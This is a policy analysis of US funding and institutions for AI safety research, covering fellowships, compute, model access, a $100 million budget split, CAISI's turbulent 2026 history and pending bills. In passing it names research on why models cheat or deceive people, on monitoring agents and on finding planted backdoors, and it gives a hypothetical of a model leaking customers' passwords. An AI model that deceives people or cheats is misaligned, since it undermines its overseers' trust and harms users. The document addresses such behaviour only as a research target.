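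Training more researchers would make every other tool work better, since safety has few specialists and new money may otherwise go mostly to raising their pay. Kraprayoon proposes a fellowship costing about $40 million a year, including a budget for grants. Doctoral students and recent graduates would get financial support, computing power and time working at government laboratories. Other researchers would join the government for fixed terms to run fast grants, and the best could later manage larger programs at NSF or DARPA. If half the money went to students and recent graduates at $100,000 a year each, it would support 200 people at a time.

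A fellow may finish the program and take a job making models more powerful. The Pentagon's SMART scholarships deal with this by requiring a year of government work for each year of support. More than 6,500 people have received them since 2006, and 91% have completed the program. A similar rule for safety researchers would help CAISI hire. It might also put off some of the best applicants, who could earn several times as much at a company.

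NSF has started a smaller effort in security. It has made the first awards in its CyberAICorps scholarship program to university projects in 11 states, according to USBE and Information Technology's *Next Generation Cybersecurity Experts for AI Era*. Kraprayoon thinks the safety fellowship could likewise begin as a pilot costing $5 million to $10 million under existing laws.

### Computing power

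The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) still exists only as a pilot. An official task force recommended it in 2023, and President Biden then started the pilot by executive order. President Trump revoked that order, but NSF has kept the pilot going. The pilot's $30 million for fiscal 2026 would buy fewer than 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, even if NSF spent nothing on electricity or staff.

The CREATE AI Act would make the resource permanent. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, introduced the House version in 2025, and a bipartisan group of four senators reintroduced the Senate version in 2026. Researchers would get computing power, datasets, training and "structured access to AI models", and NIST would work on a related project to test AI systems. These details come from FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*, which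 also noted that earlier attempts to pass the bill had failed. The bill faces the same January 3 deadline as the prize bills.

Passing the act would make the resource harder for a president to abolish, but its size would still depend on each year's appropriations. The act also wouldn't reserve any computing time for safety research, so a student working to make models faster could apply for the same chips as one studying why models deceive people. If Congress wants more safety research from the resource, it could set aside a share of the computing time, perhaps 20%.

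### Access to frontier models

A researcher may need several kinds of access to a company's model, and most of them aren't for sale:

- Asking the model questions, which anyone can pay to do, is enough to test many kinds of behavior.
- Testing the model without its safeguards shows what it could do for a thief who removed them.
- Looking inside the model while it works is necessary for most interpretability research.
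- Seeing the training records can show where a bad habit came from.

Companies have good reasons to refuse the last three. A visitor might leak the weights, learn something useful to a rival or publish an embarrassing result, and a research grant to the visitor doesn't change those risks.

CAISI gets more access than an ordinary researcher through its testing agreements, including those it signed in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI says that developers frequently give it models with reduced or no safeguards, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings. However, the companies take part voluntarily, and their agreements with CAISI don't give university researchers any right of access.

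AI Forge may help, because DARPA is offering the companies a chance to gain credibility in national security and work with talented academics. But the first round provides models through the cloud, which usually means researchers can query a company's private model but can't inspect its internals.

One solution is for the company to run the researcher's experiment. A university team could develop an interpretability method on a model that anyone can download, then send the software to Anthropic or OpenAI. The company would run it on its own computers and return the measurements without releasing the weights. This would take some staff time and computing power, which a grant could pay for. The team would need an agreement beforehand that it could publish the results, because otherwise the company could hold back any it disliked.

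The government could also make access to models a condition of its contracts. If the Pentagon wants to buy a model, it can insist that independent researchers examine it first. That would cost less than building a rival model, but it would work only with companies that want the government's business.

### Dividing $100 million

The table lists the problems each tool suits and one possible way to divide $100 million among the tools. The amounts are illustrative and would be in addition to existing funding for AI Forge and other programs.

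| Tool | Problems it suits | Main danger | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Managed program | Monitoring agents from several companies, reliable military AI | Teams meet the target without solving the problem | $25 million |
| Ordinary grants | Why models cheat or deceive, how they reason | Slow decisions | $20 million |
| Computing power and model access | Experiments on large models | Companies refuse access | $15 million |
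| Focused research organization | Tamper-detecting hardware, shared software tools | The team builds something nobody uses | $15 million |
| Prizes | Finding backdoors, resisting attacks | The contest is easier than real life | $10 million |
| Fellowship | Shortage of researchers | Fellows leave the field | $10 million |
| Fast grants | New models and sudden incidents | One official chooses badly | $5 million |
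| Advance market commitment | Secure hardware with a working prototype | The government buys an obsolete product | $0 |

The managed program gets the most money because its problems are neglected and fairly easy to measure. Its $25 million would pay for 16 projects at AI Forge's first-round limit. Officials should release the money in stages, since AI Forge hasn't yet produced results showing whether one-year projects work.

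Ordinary grants get $20 million, enough for 22 projects the size of VERITAS. They are the best way to fund research on questions that nobody knows how to turn into a target. Someone who expects the decisive discoveries to take five years or more could reasonably allocate more.

The $15 million for computing power and access would go mainly to the people who win the grants and project awards. Some of it should pay companies to run outside researchers' experiments. If the companies refuse, researchers can spend the money on models that anyone can download, and the government will know that it needs a rule rather than a larger budget.

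The focused organization could receive $5 million a year for three years to develop tamper-detecting cases. That is much less than an X-Labs team can get, but the cases are far simpler than the full secure weight module. If the cases work, the government could consider committing to buy the module, which would cost more than this whole budget.

The prizes would get the same amount that the Reliable AI Research Act would authorize over five years. A contest to find planted backdoors should come first, because its organizers can score it objectively. The fellowship would get the upper end of Kraprayoon's range for a pilot, and the fast grants would pay for 16 projects at the usual EAGER limit. If those projects did at least as well as the ones funded by ordinary grants, the next budget could move more money to fast grants.

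## Which institution should coordinate the work

A coordinator would track which agencies fund what, arrange access to the companies' models, and share test results with the rest of the government. CAISI already does part of this job, and its technical staff are well regarded. But in 2026 the White House forced out one of its directors, and the administration stopped it from publishing its reports on models. A bigger budget would let CAISI test more models but wouldn't have prevented either action.

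### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute within NIST in 2023, and leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI and serve as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government (NIST, 2025). A year later, two people familiar with the center told the news site Transformer that it was still testing and studying frontier models as it had under Biden (*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*).

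In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI and lasted four days. The White House forced him out after realizing he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months, and the administration gave no reason.

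Between those two departures, much of the center's work became less visible to the public. In May, the Commerce Department removed a description of CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website. In June, Transformer reports, the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. That month the government also blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for almost three weeks on national security grounds. CAISI seems to have done some testing a few days earlier, but the results apparently had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among the president's advisers. In July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a program for coordinating reports of software flaws, and didn't name CAISI as a participant, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

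The halt on publishing is partial. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16. NIST is also taking comments on the center's draft guidance on measuring uplift until February 22, 2027. The center can apparently still publish its methods and some findings about Chinese models, but Americans learn much less about its findings on the models they mostly use.

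In October, Trump formed a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and it reports directly to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Around the same time, the administration asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously for an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics fear the White House could soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money.

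As of December 2026, the center is officially named CAISSI, is still part of NIST, and has no permanent director. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, has been acting director since Chris Fall left (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

### What Britain does differently

UK AISI does similar work and has no more legal power over the companies than CAISI has.

| | CAISI | UK AISI |
| --- | --- | --- |
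| Yearly budget | About $15 million in fiscal 2026, including a loan | About $80 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | More than three times CAISI's |
| Usual top pay for technical staff | About $195,000 | About £145,000 ($190,000) |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Published findings | Methods, some Chinese models | Regular reports, including on unreleased models |
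| Flaws credited to it in developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable | None | Several |

Of CAISI's $15 million, $10 million comes from Congress and $5 million is half of a loan from a federal technology fund. The loan was for fiscal 2025 and 2026, so the center may now be back to $10 million.

IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on CAISI if it devoted the same share of its government budget as Britain does to its own institute. That looks too high. Britain spends $80 million on its institute out of a government budget of roughly $1.8 trillion a year. The same share of the US government's budget of about $7 trillion would be closer to $300 million, which is still 30 times what Congress provides.

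UK AISI has more researchers mainly because it can afford to hire more of them, and pay explains less of the difference than one might expect. The American salary figure is the top of the standard federal scale in Washington in 2025, which IFP used to estimate costs, and the British one comes from UK AISI's job advertisements that year. NIST can pay some senior people more, but both institutes pay far less than the companies do. The American center also lost two directors in three months, which makes it harder to recruit for.

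The developers' reports are hard to interpret. CAISI may have found fewer flaws because it has fewer testers, but it may also have found some in classified tests that no company could describe in public. More money could pay for more testers, but it would not make the classified findings public.

The differences in publication and influence between CAISI and UK AISI are mostly political. Writing up a test costs little once the staff have run it, and the administration stopped the reports without cutting CAISI's appropriation. By contrast, UK AISI's November warning to the prime minister about current safety techniques became public.

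UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. This helps the institute's findings reach people who can act on them. It also suggests that CAISI's informal line to the White House needn't be harmful in itself, though it would be if officials used it to suppress results. But UK AISI is part of a government department and no law protects it, so a less friendly prime minister could treat it much as Trump's administration has treated CAISI.

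### Serving the industry and judging it

CAISI's official duties include testing American models for dangerous abilities and defending American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. These duties could conflict. Suppose Brazil is considering a rule against models that leak customers' passwords, and CAISI's testers find that a new American model sometimes does this. The center would have a duty to report the flaw, which would give Brazil its best evidence for the rule, and a duty to argue against the rule.

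The voluntary agreements create a similar problem, because a company that dislikes CAISI's results can stop lending it models. The Associated Press compares CAISI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. That agency buys its test cars from ordinary dealers, so a manufacturer can't prevent the test. CAISI can buy access to a released model in the same way, but only the developer can lend it an unreleased model or one without safeguards.

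Serving the industry has some benefits. Engineers may tell an adviser about a problem they would hide from an inspector, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. But the United States has had trouble before when one agency both served an industry and regulated it. From 1946, the Atomic Energy Commission was in charge of developing nuclear power, and it later regulated the industry as well. Critics came to believe it neglected safety to help the industry grow, and in 1974 Congress gave regulation to a separate agency.

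The Commerce Department has a similar conflict, since its main purpose is to promote economic growth. According to Transformer, some members of the House Science Committee have therefore considered moving CAISI to the Energy, War or State Department.

Private auditors could also inspect the companies. Six companies that signed a White House accord on AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor that depends on its client for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. A government office that licensed the auditors could counter this by threatening to take a license away, but only if it were willing to annoy the companies.

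### Secrecy and open science

Some tests have to be secret, such as those that contain information about nuclear weapons. But science depends on outsiders finding mistakes, which they can't do if the test is secret.

Trump's June 2026 order on AI sets up a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. If a model crosses a secret threshold, the government asks its developer for access for up to 30 days before the model goes to selected partners. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch errors.

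If a test for dangerous capabilities were too easy, the government could hold up models that pose little danger. If the testing software failed to bring out a model's full ability, officials could approve a dangerous one. NIST's experience with the random number generator that the NSA promoted is a reason to want a second opinion.

Liu proposes choosing a coordinator from among the federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These private organizations work mainly for the government under long-term agreements. They already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. But they do depend on the agencies they would be checking, and Liu would have the Pentagon choose them, so they are less protected against pressure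 from the government than against pressure from companies.

Secrecy also makes hiring harder. Normally only US citizens can get a security clearance, and the process often takes months. Many of the best AI researchers in the country are not citizens. A coordinator could reduce the problem by having two teams. An open team would study why models cheat and publish what it learned, while a smaller cleared team would test for weapons knowledge and publish its general method and conclusion. CAISI's formal role is already to lead the unclassified evaluations, though its agreements with developers also allow classified work.

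### Making CAISI permanent

The executive branch created CAISI, and a president could abolish it without Congress's approval. Several bills would establish it in law.

The bill that has advanced furthest this year is H.R. 9363, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in June with bipartisan support, and the Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later. The June 16 draft would authorize $20 million a year and rename the office again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It would also guarantee the director a place in any White House process on AI policy and allow direct reports to the National Security Council. Under these provisions, CAISI would have taken part in the decision about Mythos and Fable, but nobody would have had to follow its advice.

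The draft does much less for CAISI's independence. The commerce secretary would choose the director through the head of NIST, and the administration could again dismiss a director after four days. The director could publish evaluations but wouldn't have to. Information from a company would stay secret unless the company agreed to release it, and no government could use it to regulate that company's activity. If a court decided that this information included test results from a model the company had lent, the company could block any embarrassing report on those results. The law would also expire after five years, so the arrangement would not be permanent.

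The $20 million budget is also small. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so the budget would cover 57 people, with nothing left for computers. It is less than the $27 million the president requested. The sponsors chose $20 million because of a House rule on spending, according to Transformer. Obernolte withdrew an amendment to raise it to $100 million, saying nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew one to lift the bill's limit of 15 specially paid experts, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Those experts could earn up to the vice president's salary, about $290,000.

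IFP has made the most detailed estimate of what CAISI needs. It puts the cost at $26 million a year for a limited center and $84 million for one able to do everything in the administration's AI Action Plan. About $52 million of the larger sum is for four main areas of work, the biggest of which is developing tests and standards. At $350,000 a person, the $52 million would pay for roughly 150 people. The rest of the budget is for computing, contractors and support staff.

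The Great American AI Act, a draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorize $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2029, according to FedScoop, enough to cover the whole estimate. It would also move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license the auditors that large developers would have to hire. The auditors would get access to company materials and report to CAISI, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Companies wouldn't have to follow their recommendations. The draft is the strongest of the bills on access, but it would also have stopped states from regulating the development of frontier models, which most Democrats wouldn't accept.

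Senators Maria Cantwell and Todd Young and two colleagues introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in February. MeriTalk reports that it would write CAISI into law, make it easier to hire technical experts and require audits of temporary fellows. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wants experts to join CAISI for "tours of duty", which is a sensible way to get people who could earn far more elsewhere. The audits matter because a tester who expects to look for a job at OpenAI next year may go easy on its models. A Senate committee approved an earlier version of the bill in 2024, but it never became law.

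U.S. Representative Ted Lieu's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) would authorize only $10 million, for one year, but it includes a useful provision that would let employees, researchers and members of the public report violations of scientific integrity anonymously. If an official rewrote a test result, the person who ran the test could report it without risking their job.

Congress could go further and give the director a fixed term. Courts might not enforce it, because in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down similar protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. But CAISI's director would have much less power, so courts might rule differently. A duty to publish would probably be more useful. If the law required CAISI to publish a summary within 60 days of a model's release and send any secret details to Congress, people would notice a missing report.

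### A larger national center

FAS proposes a national center, "CAISI+", that would stay in the Commerce Department. It would employ 80 to 150 technical staff, run its own research and advise the president on AI risks. In an emergency, its director could call a meeting of senior national security officials.

The center would also have its own computers, so it could hold a model's weights instead of testing the model on the developer's machines. It would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips. At the 2025 price of an H100, 512 chips would cost about $16 million, a small part of the $155 million to $275 million setup cost. But FAS wants the main facility to meet SL5, and nobody yet knows how to build one that does. Until such a facility exists, collecting several companies' weights in one place would create an attractive target for spies.

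FAS's proposal would authorize the center for five years, with an outside review after three. The center's direct line to the president would help protect it from the kind of neglect CAISI has suffered, but not from interference, because a president who didn't want to hear about a risk could replace the adviser.

### The Energy Department's laboratories

The Energy Department already has secure buildings, supercomputers and people who understand nuclear weapons. Private contractors run all but one of its 17 national laboratories, so most of the scientists aren't on the federal pay scale. The older laboratories have survived every change of administration since the 1940s.

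The three nuclear weapons laboratories have a good model for protecting scientific advice. Each year, their directors assess whether the weapons are safe and reliable. The law requires the energy and defense secretaries to pass these reports to the president "without change", and the president then sends them to Congress. The public sees little of this process, but no cabinet secretary can quietly delete a warning. Congress could apply the same rule to classified tests of AI models, whoever runs them.

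The Energy Department's national laboratories are less suited to open research because much of their work is secret. The department is also promoting AI through the Genesis Mission, so it would still face a conflict between using the technology and judging it. A laboratory would also still need AI companies' permission to test unreleased models. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) suggests a partnership in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses the department's computers, which would be quicker than moving the center to the department.

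### A nonprofit or industry body

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called for an independent, industry-led body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a nonprofit that supervises American stockbrokers and is funded by the fees they pay. A similar body for AI could pay competitive salaries, and the president could not dismiss its director.

Pressure from companies would be a bigger danger. FINRA has thousands of member firms, so it can punish one without endangering its own budget. If six AI companies funded a similar body equally, any of them could cut a sixth of its budget by leaving. The law also requires most brokers to join FINRA, and a federal agency oversees it. Without similar rules, an AI body would have to rely on its members' goodwill, as CAISI does.

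A nonprofit could instead support a government center. The EPIC Act would create a foundation through which companies and donors could pay for fellowships and joint projects at NIST. The foundation would be useful for training, but CAISI shouldn't use company donations to pay the people who test those companies' models. AI Forge's forum, which a nonprofit runs for DARPA, is a better precedent for distributing research money than for inspecting companies.

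### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most mental work, before China does. Although that program was not meant to make AI safe, someone could propose the same structure for safety research, with one director, a huge budget and the power to bring AI companies' best people and models together.

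The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and produced a bomb in three years. Like the Human Genome Project, it had a clear endpoint, which AI safety lacks. A single director who focused on interpretability, for example, could waste years if it didn't work on large models, while separate agencies would probably try other methods too.

The Manhattan Project's secrecy also made it less safe. Workers at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee handled enriched uranium without knowing what it was for, and physicists visiting from Los Alamos found them storing it in ways that could have started a nuclear chain reaction. Richard Feynman had to insist that the Army let him explain the danger. Soviet spies learned many of the project's secrets anyway. A secret AI project could likewise keep safety findings from hospitals or banks that need them.

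### The options compared

| Option | Political and company pressure | Pay and hiring | Models and secrets | Openness | Change of government |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI under H.R. 9363 | Little protection from either | 15 well-paid experts | Voluntary access | Publication optional | Law ends after five years |
| CAISI under the Great American AI Act draft | Still under the commerce secretary | Enough money for a full staff | Required audits | Auditors report to CAISI | Funding authorized for three years |
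| FAS's larger center | Heard by the president, but easy to replace | Special pay, 80 to 150 technical staff | Own secure computers | Mixed | Five years, then renewal |
| Energy laboratories | Some distance from both | Mostly outside the federal scale | Best for secrets | Poor | Strong |
| Industry-led nonprofit | Weak against companies | Best | Good for models, poor for secrets | Depends on its rules | Strong |
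| Single national project | Under the president's direct control | Could pay whatever it needed | Best for both | Worst | Weak if the next president has other goals |

The Future of AI Innovation Act would score much like H.R. 9363, with easier hiring.

A strengthened CAISI looks like the best coordinator, mainly because it already has the staff and the agreements, and the alternatives would take years to build. The Energy Department's laboratories could do the classified tests. NSF and DARPA should keep choosing most of the research projects, so that a president who took control of CAISI wouldn't also control every grant. This arrangement depends on a law that requires CAISI to publish its findings. Under H.R. 9363 as drafted, the administration could double CAISI's budget and still withhold its findings about American models from the public.

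### What the midterms changed

Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the new Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The current bills expire on January 3. AIP's tracker entry *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) shows no action on H.R. 9363 since the committee vote in June. Obernolte still hoped in late November to pass the Great American AI Act before the deadline, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, but a bill of nearly 270 pages has little chance of passing in a few weeks.

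A larger CAISI has better prospects after that. FedScoop reports that Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, said in June that she would have supported the $100 million amendment. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would normally become its chair and could then bring up her own bill. Kratsios has told Congress that CAISI could use more resources, so the White House may not object to the money.

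Obernolte and Trahan put some of their ideas into a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. On November 19, Trahan outlined a new version that would let states keep stricter rules. The change should please Democrats, but the companies may fight it because they wanted a single national standard, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) suggests.

Trump can still veto anything that limits his control over CAISI. To override him, Democrats would need votes from about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any AI laws uncertain for this reason. Congress could fairly easily give CAISI more money, but a duty to publish would be harder to pass.

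Democrats can hold hearings without the president's signature. From January, their committees can subpoena the officials who stopped CAISI's reports and request the reports. They may first have to settle which committee is in charge, since some incoming chairs are lobbying against a special AI panel that would take over part of their work.
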